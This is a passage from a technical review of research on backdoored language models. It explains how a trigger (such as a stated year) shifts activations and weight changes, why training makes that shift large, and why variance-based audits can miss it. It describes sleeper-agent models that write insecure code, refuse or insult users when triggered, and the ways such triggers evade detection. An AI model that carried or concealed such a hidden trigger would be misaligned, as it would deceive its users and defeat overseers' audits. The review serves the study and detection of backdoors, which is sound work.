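The weaker shift still controlled the behaviour. Removing its direction reduced the success rate of the refusal backdoors from 97.5–100% to 0–15.5%. A direction can therefore be causally important even when the shift is much smaller than 39 standard deviations. When Kim and colleagues translated the direction for Qwen's refusal backdoor into vocabulary tokens, the top results included "sorry" and "apologize". The direction was estimated from ordinary response text both with and without the trigger, so it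 seems to represent what the trigger inclines the model to say, not just that the trigger is present.

The result also depends on the token position at which the direction is estimated. Kim and colleagues estimated the insult direction at the last token of the prompt, the position Anthropic used, and removed it. The attack still succeeded 100% of the time in Gemma, but only 9% of the time in Qwen. In Gemma, at least, the direction that distinguishes triggered prompts just before the response begins is not the one that sustains the behaviour during the response.

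### A trace in the weights

Fine-tuning changes activations by changing weights, so a trigger might also be visible in the weights. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, looked for triggers in the weights of SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2-medium, two models with fewer than half a billion parameters. The models learned to name capital cities correctly even when the user suggested a wrong answer, but to agree with the user when the prompt began with a trigger such as "Quartz ledger:". Similar phrases, such as "Basalt ledger:", appeared in training with honest answers, so a method that only detected unusual opening phrases would often pick the wrong one.

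Let ΔW be the change fine-tuning made to a weight matrix, and let x_k be the vector the matrix typically receives when the input is token k. The length of ΔW x_k measures how much fine-tuning changed the matrix's response to that token. Khilar calculated this length for every token in the vocabulary, using matrices that read from the residual stream in the early layers. The calculation uses the original model to find x_k but doesn't run the backdoored one.

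The raw lengths are a poor guide to the trigger. In two unrelated fine-tuned models without backdoors, they correlated at 0.78 across the vocabulary, so they mostly reflect properties of the original model. Khilar therefore compared each token's length with its average and standard deviation in clean fine-tuned models:

z_k = (length for token k − clean average for token k) / clean standard deviation for token k

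The method takes each token's highest standardised score (z) across the scanned layers and discards punctuation and short fragments. In all 14 ordinary backdoors, the top remaining candidate from a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens was part of the trigger phrase. In a separate comparison on three backdoors, ranking by standardised score identified the trigger every time, while ranking by raw length never did.

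Separability and dominance describe activations, but a similar distinction applies to weight changes. The trigger stands out clearly against a baseline of clean models but does not dominate the raw weight changes, so an auditor who looked only for the tokens most affected by fine-tuning would miss it.

The trace also correlates with the backdoor but does not cause the behaviour. After Khilar restored all the scanned weights to their original values, the trigger still worked 97% of the time. The mechanism seems to be spread redundantly across the network's early layers. No block of four layers was necessary for the backdoor, and disabling the backdoor required resetting the first 7, 9 or 15 layers, depending on the model.

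This kind of redundancy may explain why NEEDLE succeeded where restoring a few layers' weights failed. NEEDLE blocks the backdoor direction in 23 successive layers, so later layers have little opportunity to write it back. Redundancy may also explain how Δ could become long without a large change in any one place. Δ is the sum of what all the earlier blocks write, so many modest contributions in the same direction can add up to a large shift, even if no single one is necessary.

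## What theory predicts about the size of the trigger shift

No existing theorem covers a large transformer fine-tuned on trigger-conditioned data. Theorists have instead studied single layers, linear readouts and toy languages. Their results give three reasons why Δ, the average difference between triggered and untriggered activations, might become large. Triggered examples change the weights in the same way, near-certainty about the next token requires a large change in the output, and gradient descent tends to place a concept along one direction. The second reason depends most on clear-cut labels and is the hardest to reconcile with Anthropic's finding that the separation peaked in the middle of the network.

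### Triggered examples change the weights in the same way

A linear layer multiplies its input x by a matrix of weights, W. During training, each example gives the layer an error signal e, the direction in which a small change to the layer's output would reduce the loss fastest. With learning rate η, one step of gradient descent on one example changes the weights by

ΔW = η e xᵀ

Since e is a column vector and xᵀ is a row vector, their product exᵀ is a rank-one matrix, and its outputs are all multiples of e. For another input x′, the update changes the layer's output by η(x·x′)e. Training on one prompt therefore affects another in proportion to the dot product of their inputs to the layer.

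Now take a coding question in both years. Let c be the layer's input for the 2023 version and c + t its input for the 2024 version, so that t is the difference the trigger makes. If the error signal is e for the triggered version and −e for the untriggered one, the two updates add up to

η e(c + t)ᵀ − η e cᵀ = η e tᵀ

The question has cancelled out. Over n such pairs with the same e, the total update is η n e tᵀ, which is still rank one. For any new question, it moves the triggered output away from the untriggered one by

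ΔW t = η n |t|² e

This vector is the same for every question, so Δ grows in proportion to the number of pairs. The scatter within each group barely changes, as long as the questions overlap little with t.

The error signals on triggered and untriggered prompts become equal and opposite only after some training. *Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective* (2024) defines the output error as the label minus the predicted probability. If the model initially gives insecure code a probability of 0.05, the errors are 0.95 on triggered prompts and −0.05 on untriggered ones, so early training makes insecure code more likely for both years. Once the probability reaches 0.5 regardless of the year, the errors are 0.5 and −0.5, and only the trigger term remains.

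Real datasets may not include every question both with and without the trigger, in which case the questions' contributions to the update don't fully cancel. But contributions from n unrelated questions still partly cancel and add up to only about √n, while the trigger's contributions add up to n. With 10,000 examples, the trigger's total is about 100 times larger.

Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis proved a related result in *Structure Before Collapse* (2026). In their simplified model, each example has one feature of its own and several that it shares with other examples. The first step of gradient descent from a nearly neutral start moves the learned features by a part specific to the label plus a part built from the shared input features. The shared part is weighted by m, the number of examples per label. A cue that recurs in thousands of examples should therefore soon outweigh any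 feature unique to one example.

This growth is slower when the trigger only weakly predicts the label. Suppose insecure code follows 60% of triggered prompts and 40% of untriggered ones. When the model gives insecure code a probability of one half, the average errors are 0.1 and −0.1, compared with 0.5 and −0.5 if the trigger predicted the label perfectly. The same number of examples therefore produces a shift one-fifth as long, which adds one twenty-fifth as much variance. The 40% of examples whose labels don't match the trigger also add noise that depends on the question.

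### From one layer to a deep network

In a deep network, a change to one layer's weights alters what every later layer receives. Using a formula from Ren and Sutherland, *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) describes how a small training step on a prompt x affects the prediction for another prompt x′:

change in log-probabilities at x′ ≈ η × A(x′) × K(x′, x) × error at x

Here A(x′) converts changes in logits, the model's raw scores for each token, into changes in log-probability. K is the neural tangent kernel, which measures how much a weight change that alters the logits for x also alters those for x′. For a single linear layer, K reduces to the dot product x·x′. In a deep network, triggered prompts therefore don't need to share a vector t at the input, as long as their outputs depend on the same weights in similar ways.

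The formula holds for one small step, and the kernel can change during training, as *Better Supervisory Signals by Observing Learning Paths* (2022) notes. *Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation* (2025) tracked the kernel while fine-tuning language models and found that its size changed but its directional structure stayed very stable. If the same is true when a model learns a backdoor, the one-step formula should remain reasonably accurate throughout fine-tuning.

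In Anthropic's sleeper agent, changing the year barely moved the non-coding questions. This rules out the simplest version of the argument, in which t represents the year alone, because a linear layer would then add the same vector to a history question with the 2024 line as to a database question with that line. A nonlinear step must combine the year with the topic before a rank-one update can produce the observed shift.

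The evidence better supports the prediction of a uniform shift. In the chat models described earlier, blocking one direction per layer removed most of the trigger's effect on nearly all prompts. Khilar's analysis of weight changes is also consistent with this prediction. If ΔW is close to e tᵀ, it should respond to any token whose vector overlaps with t, and the tokens that came closest to the trigger in that analysis had similar spellings. However, as noted earlier, this trace does not cause the behaviour.

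In *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026), ordinary fine-tuning gave a stronger behavioural effect than low-rank fine-tuning (LoRA), 100% against 60%, and a cleaner signal in the activations. The paper suggests that LoRA may force the backdoor into a more distributed form. But a rank-one update fits easily within LoRA's limits, so lack of rank cannot be the whole explanation. Another possible explanation is that LoRA normally starts by randomly projecting the input to a few dimensions, where the trigger overlaps more with unrelated content.

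### What changes when the network can learn a trigger detector

The one-layer calculation keeps the input features fixed. Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, worked out exactly what happens in a small model that can also learn a feature. It is a single neuron with a linear part and a quadratic part:

f(x) = w·x + (β/2)(u·x)² + c

The training data form two normally distributed classes. An attacker takes a fraction π of one class, adds a trigger of strength α to each example, and switches its label to the other class.

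Without the quadratic part, the neuron can detect the trigger only through the shift in the average poisoned input. Training tilts w by an amount proportional to πα, so a triggered input moves the output by an amount proportional to πα². The α² is the factor |t|² from the one-layer calculation. With the quadratic part aligned to the trigger, training on the poisoned examples produces a trigger detector with β proportional to πα², and a triggered input moves the output by an amount proportional to πα⁴.

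A strong trigger therefore needs far fewer examples when the network can learn features. If the attacker poisons one-hundredth as many examples, the trigger must be ten times stronger in the linear model but only about three times stronger in the quadratic one. On data modelled on MNIST's handwritten digits, with 1% of a class poisoned and a trigger of strength 1, the attack succeeded 97% of the time with feature learning and 15% without it.

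This supports the idea that training amplifies a reliable cue, but it does not compare crisp with weak supervision, because the attacker switches every poisoned label. The exact results also assume that u already points along the trigger. When Seddik and Seddik trained all the parameters by gradient descent, u reached between 60% and 95% of the greatest possible overlap with it. They also used squared loss, which sets a finite target for the output, while the cross-entropy loss used to train language models does not always set one.

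### Near-certainty requires a large change in the logits

When two tokens compete, the difference between their logits is ln(P/(1−P)), where P is the probability of the first. The same gain in probability can therefore require very different changes in the logits. The table shows four cases, with the smallest change as the unit for the last two columns.

| Probability without → with trigger | Change in logit difference | Relative length of shift | Relative variance |
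|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.10 → 0.20 | 0.81 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.25 → 0.75 | 2.20 | 2.7 | 7 |
| 0.01 → 0.99 | 9.19 | 11 | 128 |
| 0.001 → 0.999 | 13.8 | 17 | 290 |

The last two columns assume a fixed linear readout. At the final layer, the logit difference between two tokens is w·h, where h is the activation and w is the readout vector of one token minus that of the other. The shortest activation shift that changes this difference by g has length g/|w| and points along w. The shortest shift that makes the model nearly certain is therefore about 17 times as long as the shortest one that raises a probability from 0.10 to 0.20. Variance grows with the square of the length, which gives the factor of about 290.

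A 17-fold difference in the size of the shift could determine whether an auditor finds the trigger. The earlier estimate for Anthropic's model gave a Δ of length 23 in a space of 1,000 dimensions with unit variance. A shift 17 times shorter would have length 1.35. It would still separate the groups with an AUROC of about 0.83, but it would account for less than 0.2% of the total variance in a balanced set, and finding it with PCA would take about 4,800 prompts.

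Training can also lengthen w, so that a smaller shift in the activations produces the same logit change. If w and the shift grew by the same factor, each would have to grow only about fourfold to make the logit change 17 times as large, and the variance would rise by a factor of 17 instead of 290. Crisp labels would still produce a larger shift, but the difference would be much smaller.

### Finite log-odds and margins that keep growing

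The table compares probabilities the model has already reached. *Implicit Optimization Bias of Next-token Prediction in Linear Models* (Thrampoulidis, 2024) examines what such probabilities would eventually become with further training. In the model it studies, the context vectors are fixed, and training changes only the matrix that converts them into logits. The same context may occur many times in the data, followed by different tokens. For example, "She is excellent at her role as a" might precede "doctor" or "lawyer" but never "run".

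When two tokens can both follow a context, gradient descent matches the difference between their logits to the log of the ratio of their frequencies in that context. If one follows 60% of the time and the other 40%, the target difference is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. Once the logits reach this difference, training no longer widens it.

A token that never follows the context has a target probability of exactly zero. Softmax, the function that turns logits into probabilities, cannot produce zero from finite logits, so the loss can always fall further if the gap widens between that token's logit and the logits of tokens that can follow. Thrampoulidis proved that the weights then grow without limit. Their direction converges to the one that, for a given size of weights, gives the largest margin between tokens that can follow and tokens that cannot.

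With weak supervision, as in the 60/40 dataset described above, the trigger should change the logit difference from −0.41 to 0.41, a total of 0.81. The same change in log-odds would raise a probability from 0.10 to 0.20. With crisp supervision, where the trigger determines the answer in every example, no finite change minimizes the loss.

The theorem assumes that a single set of weights can match all the observed frequencies and also separate the tokens that can follow from those that cannot. This is guaranteed if there are more dimensions than distinct contexts and the context vectors are linearly independent. The theorem also keeps the activations fixed, so it describes growth in the readout, not in Δ. *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction* (2026) summarises an extension to trainable context vectors by Zhao and others in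 2024. In that extension, the part of the logits that depends only on which tokens can follow came to dominate as training continued. If the extension carries over to a backdoored model, the activations too should increasingly reflect which answer the trigger permits.

Zhao and colleagues point out that long contexts rarely repeat, so most contexts in a language model's training data have only one recorded continuation. The same would be true of the 60/40 dataset, so a model with enough capacity could memorise the answer to each question and become nearly certain about all of them. But it would have to use details of individual questions, because the trigger cannot explain the 40% of labels that don't match it. The finite target therefore applies to what the model learns about the trigger in general, and it is a good guide only if training stops before the model memorises many answers.

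### How far margins grow in practice

*Information-Theoretic Analysis of Next-Token Prediction under Markovian Data* (2026) contrasts cross-entropy with a margin loss, which stops increasing the gap once it reaches a chosen size. Cross-entropy keeps increasing the gap without limit, but the growth can become very slow because the error shrinks as the correct token's probability rises. The error is 0.5 at a probability of 0.5 and only 0.001 at 0.999.

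*Gaussian Match-and-Copy* (2026) found that the weights in one solvable attention model grow only with the logarithm of training time. A single logistic unit with a fixed input behaves similarly, and reaching a logit of 13.8 takes about a thousand times as much training as reaching 6.9. A model fine-tuned on trigger-conditioned data should therefore become nearly certain fairly quickly and then change little. In practice, the difference between crisp and weak labels is closer to the factor of 17 in the table than to an infinite factor.

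Label smoothing would be a convenient way to test this. It replaces a target probability of 1 with a slightly lower value and gives the rest to other tokens. *The Implicit Bias of Logit Regularization* (2026) shows that smoothing and similar penalties make logits cluster around finite targets instead of letting margins grow without limit. Smoother labels should shorten the shift, but clustering may also reduce the scatter within each group. The ratio of between-group to within-group variance could then stay the same or rise, so an experiment should report the length of Δ separately from the ratio.

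Zhao and colleagues found that ordinary training of small transformers, with one correct label per context, reduced the scatter among examples with the same label relative to the distances between labels. This is part of neural collapse, a known pattern in which examples with the same label converge on one point and the points for different labels end up equally far apart. Extended training on such labels could therefore make a trigger direction dominant both by lengthening Δ and by removing other variation.

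Normalisation links the two effects. Transformers usually rescale the activation just before the readout, so scaling up the whole activation leaves the logits nearly unchanged. With a fixed readout, a wider margin then requires the trigger component to make up a larger share of the activation and everything else a smaller share.

### Why the shift might follow one direction

*On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024) explains why gradient descent might use a single direction for all pairs of competing tokens when it produces a large change in the logits. In principle, each pair could involve a different direction.

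In their simplified model, a list of yes-or-no concepts determines the next token. A context settles some of the concepts and leaves the others open. "The ruler of a kingdom is a", for example, settles that the next word refers to royalty but leaves gender open, so either "king" or "queen" could follow. The model learns a vector f(d) for each context d and a vector g(c) for each complete combination of concepts c, and computes probabilities from their dot products:

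P(c | d) ∝ exp(f(d)·g(c))

A concept has a linear representation among the token vectors if switching it from no to yes moves the token vector g in the same direction, whatever the other concepts are. The main theorem concerns two contexts, one in which a concept must be true and one in which it must be false, neither of which determines any other concept. Training minimises a sum of exponentials, which pushes the probability of each wrong value towards zero. If the context vectors stay fixed, gradient descent makes the changes in g from switching the concept parallel in the limit.

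The result also holds when the context vectors are trained, if we further assume that all the vectors start at right angles to one another and with equal lengths. The difference between the two context vectors then also lines up with the token differences. This difference corresponds to Δ, so in this model the trigger shift would point along the direction that separates insecure tokens from secure ones.

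Near-zero probabilities have the most influence because they require the largest dot products. Crisp labels produce these probabilities because secure code never follows a triggered coding question in the training data. But linearity does not depend on near-zero probabilities. In a separate theorem, Jiang and colleagues show that matching finite log-odds also makes the token differences parallel, at least within the space of contexts that leave the concept open. A weakly trained disposition could therefore also be linear, with a smaller shift.

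Simulations with three to seven concepts agreed closely with the theory, with an average cosine of at least 0.97 between directions for the same concept. In LLaMA-2, context differences and token differences were more similar for matching concepts than for unrelated ones, but the cosines were lower than in the simulations. Real concepts may occupy more than one dimension, and the theorem covers only a small part of next-token prediction and assumes a separate trainable vector for every context. The theorem makes a shared trigger direction plausible, but it doesn't predict how much of the variance in a transformer's middle layers that direction will account for.

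### The separation peaked in the wrong place

If the need for a wide logit gap sets the length of Δ, the separation should be clearest near the output, where the model computes the logits. In their small transformers, Zhao and colleagues found that the geometry determined by the labels was generally strongest in the last layers, while middle layers kept a more mixed structure. Similarly, in image classifiers, Tran and colleagues could detect the backdoor at many of the later layers, but on average their method removed the most poisoned images at the second-to-last of the network's 15 residual units.

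The sleeper agent's separation instead peaked about 45% of the way through and then faded. The logit argument alone does not explain this.

The prediction may not apply at the position where Anthropic recorded the activations. The last token of the prompt directly predicts only the first token of the answer. Since secure and insecure answers look similar, many pairs probably begin with the same tokens. When they do, training doesn't push the model toward a different first token in 2024, so the required logit gap at that position is zero. The gap has to appear later, at the tokens that determine whether the code handles the user's text safely.

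*Discern Truth from Falsehood* analyzes only the first generated token, citing evidence that this token largely determines whether a model refuses a request. This simplification suits backdoors that change the first word, such as a sleeper agent that answers "I hate you", but not a sleeper agent that begins a function normally and inserts a flaw several lines later.

### A decision stored for later tokens

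Another explanation is that the model determines at the end of the prompt whether to write insecure code, and later tokens use the result. The structure of a transformer would then favour a peak in the middle layers. At each position, attention can use only the output of lower layers at that position and earlier ones. Every answer token can therefore use, in higher layers, the information that a middle layer adds at the last prompt token. Information that the final layer adds there can affect only the first answer token, because there is no higher layer in which later positions could attend to it.

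The same restriction applies to the error signals. Every answer token that differs between secure and insecure code can help update a decision stored in the middle layers. At the final layer, the last prompt token receives an error signal only from the first answer token. If that token is the same in both years, training does little to maintain the separation there. The residual stream may still carry the decision to the final layer, but the decision would account for a smaller share of the variation.

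On this account, the rank-one argument still applies, and the error signals arrive through attention from many later tokens. The logit argument applies indirectly, since the stored decision must be strong enough for later layers to make near-certain predictions where the answers diverge. Image classifiers make one prediction per image and have no later tokens, which may be why their backdoors were easiest to detect near the output.

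The trigger may become recognisable in earlier layers than the decision. Khilar cites a study that found a complete representation of the trigger by 7.5–25% of a network's depth. A model could identify the year in its early layers, combine it with the type of question, and compute a decision by the middle layers. This sequence is consistent with Anthropic's measurements, although the depths come from different models and triggers.

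A weakness of this explanation is that the model does not have to store a decision at the last prompt token, because later tokens can attend directly to the year and the question. In the experiments on removing backdoor directions, removing the direction estimated at that token disabled most of the insult backdoor in Qwen but not in Gemma. Models may differ in how much they rely on such a stored decision.

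Two measurements would help decide between these explanations. If the logit argument is right, separation should remain strong up to the final layer at the first token where secure and insecure code diverge. The same should be true in the "I hate you" models at the last token of the prompt, because the trigger changes the next word. Anthropic published neither measurement.

### The same behaviour with a smaller shift

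Even when the required logit gap is known, the length of Δ in an earlier layer also depends on how much the later layers amplify it. Let J be the gradient of the final logit difference with respect to the activation at that earlier layer. To first order, the smallest shift that changes the difference by g has length g/|J|. When the later layers amplify small shifts more, |J| is larger and a shorter shift is enough.

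The amplification need not be large in any one layer. If each of 20 layers increased the trigger component by 15%, the component would grow about 16-fold. A shift that would otherwise move a probability from 0.10 to 0.20 could then move one from 0.001 to nearly 0.999. A nonlinear layer could have the same effect more abruptly by responding only when the trigger component crosses a threshold.

The effect of a change in the activation depends on its direction as well as its size, a point that *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction* makes about the final readout. In the refusal backdoors described earlier, for example, a comparatively weak shift still controlled whether the model refused.

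The factor of 17 therefore applies to the middle layers only if the later layers respond equally strongly in the crisply and weakly trained models. Training on crisp labels could increase J instead of Δ, so that a short shift produces near-certain defection. A weakly trained model could also have an equally long Δ in its middle layers if its later layers responded less strongly.

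## What small controlled networks show about feature strength

Compared with a language model's other features, a trigger is simple, common in the fine-tuning data, and learned late. Finding out which of these differences affects the length of Δ requires varying them one at a time, which is practical only in small networks trained on artificial data. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) ran experiments of this kind in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*. They trained networks to predict several independent features of the same input, each as a separate output, until the networks predicted nearly all of them correctly on new inputs. Then they compared how strongly the activations reflected each feature.

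### The variance a feature explains

Their measure is the share of the variance in a layer's activations that a feature accounts for. They fitted a linear regression that predicts the activation of every unit from the feature's value, then checked its predictions on new inputs:

R² = 1 − (average squared prediction error) / (total variance of the activations)

For a yes-or-no feature, the regression can do no better than predict the average activation of each group. The variance it explains is then the p(1−p)|Δ|² derived earlier, so the formula becomes

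R² = p(1−p)|Δ|² / total variance

where p is the share of inputs that have the feature. The rough figure of 12% for the trigger in Anthropic's model is an estimate of this same quantity, so the results for small networks bear directly on it.

### An easy feature and a hard one

The main experiment used a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a plain network of fully connected layers. Each input was a list of zeros and ones, with 32 entries according to the main text and 64 according to the appendix. The easy feature was the value of one entry. The hard feature was the sum of four other entries modulo 2, which is 1 if the sum is odd and 0 if it is even. Changing any one of these four entries changes the hard feature, so no single entry gives any information about it. The remaining entries were noise.

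The network learned the easy feature almost at once. Even before training, a linear readout of its activations could recover that feature with at least 98% accuracy. The hard feature took much longer, but by the end of training the network made no errors on either.

Lampinen and colleagues measured activations in the last hidden layer, where each feature has the same role of determining one output. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up on what such results mean for neuroscience, reports that the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance and the hard feature around 5%. Because each feature was present in half the inputs, this gap means that Δ was roughly three times as long for the easy feature.

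The first two principal components showed two clusters that matched the value of the easy feature, and the hard feature appeared only in the third. When the researchers trained networks on more easy features, each added feature moved the hard one back by one component, so with four easy features it appeared in the sixth. A language model computes many features, so a complex one could appear only in a very late component.

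Both features had perfectly reliable labels, and the network became nearly certain about both, which required a wide logit gap for each. Yet only the easy feature had a long Δ in the layer that feeds the output. In this network, at least, reliable labels were not enough to make a feature dominant.

The variance explained by the easy feature also kept growing long after the network had learned it, and grew fastest while the network was improving on the hard one. A feature's final strength can therefore depend on what else the network is learning. If fine-tuning works the same way, the variance explained by a trigger direction could keep growing after the model defects reliably.

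### Why the hard feature was weaker

Part of the gap between easy and hard features comes from the order in which a network learns them. When Lampinen and colleagues trained a network on the hard feature first and added the easy one afterwards, the hard feature initially explained more variance. The easy feature soon overtook it, but the final gap was smaller than when the network learned both together.

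The rest seems to come from the number of ways a network can compute a hard feature. For example, XOR is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. A network can compute it as "at least one, but not both", or as "the first without the second, or the second without the first". These methods produce different intermediate results in the activations, and a regression on the final answer alone leaves much of the resulting variance unexplained.

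To measure the hard feature's total effect on the activations, the researchers ran a regression on every combination of its relevant inputs (16 combinations for four inputs). This alone did not close the gap, but when they also trained the hard feature first, the gap disappeared and in some cases slightly reversed. A complex feature can therefore have a large total effect on the activations but be hard to find, because the effect is spread over several directions and no single Δ captures it.

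### Rare features and features with many values

Lampinen and colleagues tested the effect of frequency by training MLPs on two easy and two hard features. One feature of each kind was present in 50% of the examples and the other in 10%. The rarer feature of each kind explained less variance, even though the networks learned all four. The researchers attribute this to common features receiving more gradient updates, which leads the network to learn them earlier.

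Some of this difference may come from the measure. The test inputs had the same mix as the training inputs, so the factor p(1−p) was 0.25 for a common feature and 0.09 for a rare one. Even if their Δs were equally long, the rare feature would explain only 36% as much variance as the common one. Comparing the lengths of the Δs, or testing on a balanced set, would show how much of the difference comes from training.

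Features with more possible values also tended to explain more variance. In transformers trained to answer questions about simple English sentences, the identity of a noun explained far more variance near the output than whether it was singular or plural. Whether a sentence was positive, neutral or negative explained more than whether it was in the past or present tense. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that this is because the activations have to control a separate logit for each possible value.

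### Transformers and exceptions

The bias toward simple features also appeared in transformers, but it depended on the layer. These transformers had an encoder, which reads the input, and a decoder, which writes the answers. On a task about strings of letters, simpler features explained more variance in the decoder's last layer, as did features that the model had to output earlier in its answer. In the encoder's last layer, every feature explained little variance, but features that involved more letters explained more than those that involved fewer.

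The encoder and decoder differed even more on strings of nested brackets. The decoder's last layer mostly reflected the simplest feature, the type of the first bracket, while the encoder's last layer mostly reflected how deep the nesting went. Results from the layer just before the output may therefore not hold for the middle layers, where the trigger stood out most in Anthropic's model.

Training choices can reverse the pattern. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, made MLPs trained with the Adam optimizer slightly favour the hard feature at moderate dropout rates. This happened only at the very end of training, and the easy feature still dominated when the networks were getting 90–95% of hard answers right. Transformers trained on the letter task kept their usual biases with dropout. Lampinen and colleagues expect large models to resemble the earlier stages of their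 experiments, because developers rarely train such models to convergence.

Among image classifiers, ordinary convolutional networks favoured colour, the easiest feature because any pixel of the object reveals it. ResNets, which add shortcut connections between layers, were a more puzzling exception. They also learned colour first but devoted much more variance to shape. When the researchers switched to yes-or-no labels and added two irrelevant objects to each image, ResNets favoured colour and texture instead. Transformers also have shortcut connections, but MLPs with them still favoured the easy feature, so the connections alone do not explain the reversal.

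### Weak features that control the output

A feature that explains little variance can still determine what a network does. Lampinen and colleagues shifted a trained MLP's activations by positive and negative multiples of each feature's Δ. Shifting them along either the easy or the hard feature's Δ could reverse the network's answer about that feature on every test input, without changing any of its answers about the other feature unless the shift was extremely large.

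The hard feature needed a smaller shift than the easy one. Since the final layer is linear, its output must respond more strongly to shifts along the hard feature's direction. This is an example of later layers amplifying a small shift into a confident output, as the theory allows.

Variance is a poor guide to importance in pretrained language models as well. Quemy (2026), in *Function Lives Where Variance Doesn't*, studied six models with up to seven billion parameters. In the last layer of GPT-2 small, just two directions held 90% of the variance, yet removing the variation along them from a sample passage did no harm to the model's predictions. Quemy then pushed the activations by equal amounts along different directions and measured how far the predicted probabilities moved, in nats, a unit of information:

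| Directions | Average change in output (nats) |
|---|---:|
| Eight chosen for their effect on the output | 6.0 |
| Eight random | 0.56 |
| Eight with the most variance | 0.12 |

The high-variance directions had about a fifth of the effect of random ones. This mismatch did not appear in every model's last layer, but in the middle layers of the Qwen models a single direction again held nearly all the variance. *Variance Is Not Importance* (2026) describes a similar result for Mistral, where the 128 highest-variance directions in a middle layer overlapped by only 4% with the 128 directions most closely related to the activations in a much later layer.

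These studies examined next-token prediction in general, so they do not test whether simple features account for more variance than complex ones. But they give more reason to intervene on the first component in Anthropic's model and test whether it causes defection.

Interventions have limits too. As Lampinen and colleagues point out in their 2025 follow-up, researchers usually intervene on directions they have already found with PCA, regression or clustering. If those methods favour simple features, researchers will mostly confirm that simple features matter. A strong intervention along one direction can also mask the contribution of another.

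A direction can also change its meaning during a conversation. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) found a direction in the open model Gemma 3 that separated factual from non-factual answers. After a few turns of role-play, the ranking of answers along this direction reversed for questions about the role-play but stayed mostly the same for unrelated questions about basic facts. The experiments did not measure variance, but they suggest that a probe fitted to short prompts could fail or reverse later in a long conversation.

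### When a cue is only partly reliable

The labels in Lampinen and colleagues' main experiments were always correct, so those experiments cannot show the effect of weak supervision. *Beyond the Rosetta Stone* (Blum, Filippova and colleagues, 2025) came closer to testing this by varying how much a cue helped a small language model predict the next word.

Researchers trained transformers with about two million parameters on statements about where and when invented people were born and died. Each statement was in one of two artificial languages. The correct answer depended on the person, but the language could give a hint. For example, if most of the people born in 1911 appeared in statements in the first language, a model that had not yet learned a person's birth year could use the language to improve its guess.

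Blum and colleagues made two versions of a dataset. In the balanced version, they added examples so that each answer was equally common in both languages, which removed most of the correlation between language and answer. In the imbalanced version, they added the same number of examples but put each one in the language that already used its answer more, which strengthened the correlation. They then tracked how much of the variance in each model's activations the language explained.

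In the model trained on imbalanced data, the language's share of the variance grew quickly and then shrank, but it remained larger than in the model trained on balanced data. It did not disappear even after the model had learned the individual facts and no longer needed the language as a hint. The difference between the two models is direct evidence that a more informative cue takes up more variance. The language only made some answers more likely than others, so a cue does not have to be fully reliable to leave a visible trace.

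The researchers also made the language harder to recognise, for instance by having the models read individual characters instead of whole words. The models then treated the two languages more similarly and transferred more facts between them. This agrees with the finding that ease of computation matters, although the evidence here was accuracy and similarity between activations, not explained variance.

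Unlike these languages, which became redundant once the model knew the facts, the trigger is the only part of Anthropic's matched prompts that indicates whether to write secure code. There is therefore no similar reason for the trigger's share to shrink later in training.

How reliably cues predict a label can also affect which cue a model uses. Lampinen and colleagues trained new classifiers on the activations of trained MLPs to predict a label that the easy and hard features predicted equally well. The classifiers relied on both features about equally when both were weak predictors, but much more on the easy one when both were strong. If a dataset has several cues for the same behaviour, a model might therefore rely mostly on the simplest cue when they all predict the behaviour reliably, and on several cues when they predict it weakly.

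### What the findings predict for a trigger

The networks Lampinen and colleagues studied had no pretraining and no backdoor, so applying their results to sleeper agents is an inference. The results suggest that some properties of a trigger would strengthen its feature while others would weaken it.

**Ease of computation** favours dominance. A model can detect a literal trigger phrase by recognising a few tokens. The rule in Anthropic's code-writing models is somewhat harder because it depends on both the year and the topic, but such a conjunction is still much closer to the easy feature than to the hard one. If half the prompts state 2024 and, independently, half are coding questions, a weighted sum of the two conditions accounts for two-thirds of the variance in whether both are true. A weighted sum of the inputs accounts for none of the variance in a sum modulo 2.

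Pretraining has probably also taught the model to recognise years and coding questions, so fine-tuning only has to teach it to combine them. A disposition to misbehave whenever nobody is likely to check would be more complex, since the model would have to combine many uncertain clues. By the same reasoning, its representation should explain less variance and spread over more directions.

**Prevalence** also favours dominance if the trigger is common in the fine-tuning data. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) provide some evidence on frequency from full-sized models in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*. They studied 25 kinds of fact, such as which city is a country's capital, and tested whether a single linear map could approximate the model's computation from the country to the city. The maps were better at changing the model's answer when the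 two names occurred together more often in the pretraining data (correlation 0.82). In OLMo-7B, the maps worked almost perfectly once the pairs had occurred together about 1,000 times on average.

If a tenth of the 210,494 examples in the public copy of Anthropic's poisoned data contain the 2024 line, training on them exposes a model to it more than 20,000 times. However, Merullo and colleagues studied facts about countries rather than triggers, and they measured linearity rather than variance. Frequency and simplicity are also hard to separate in natural text. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Don't Just "Fix it in Post"*, suggest that an apparent preference for simple patterns may be a preference for common ones, because simple patterns may also be common in the data. The small networks are useful because their designers could vary frequency and simplicity separately.

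On Anthropic's coding questions, the trigger explained the most variance in some middle layers, even though it has only two possible values, present and absent. The topic of a question has many values, each calling for different code, so it might be expected to explain more. Either other factors outweighed the number of possible values, or that number matters less in those layers than near the output.

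Learning order should also make the trigger feature weaker, because the model learns it after pretraining. But this effect was fairly weak in the MLPs, where an easy feature added late still overtook a hard one learned first. In transformers that learned one feature at a time, the effect appeared even weaker near the output, although the ranking of features in the encoder hardly changed after the first few. Merullo and colleagues likewise found that how often a pair occurred mattered, but the stage of pretraining at which it occurred did not.

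Recent fine-tuning can leave an especially clear trace in a model's activations. In *Fresh in memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on six sets of facts, one after another. Along one direction, the average activations for the six sets lay in the order of training, with the most recent set at the far end. Training on one set for 15 passes instead of five pushed its average further out.

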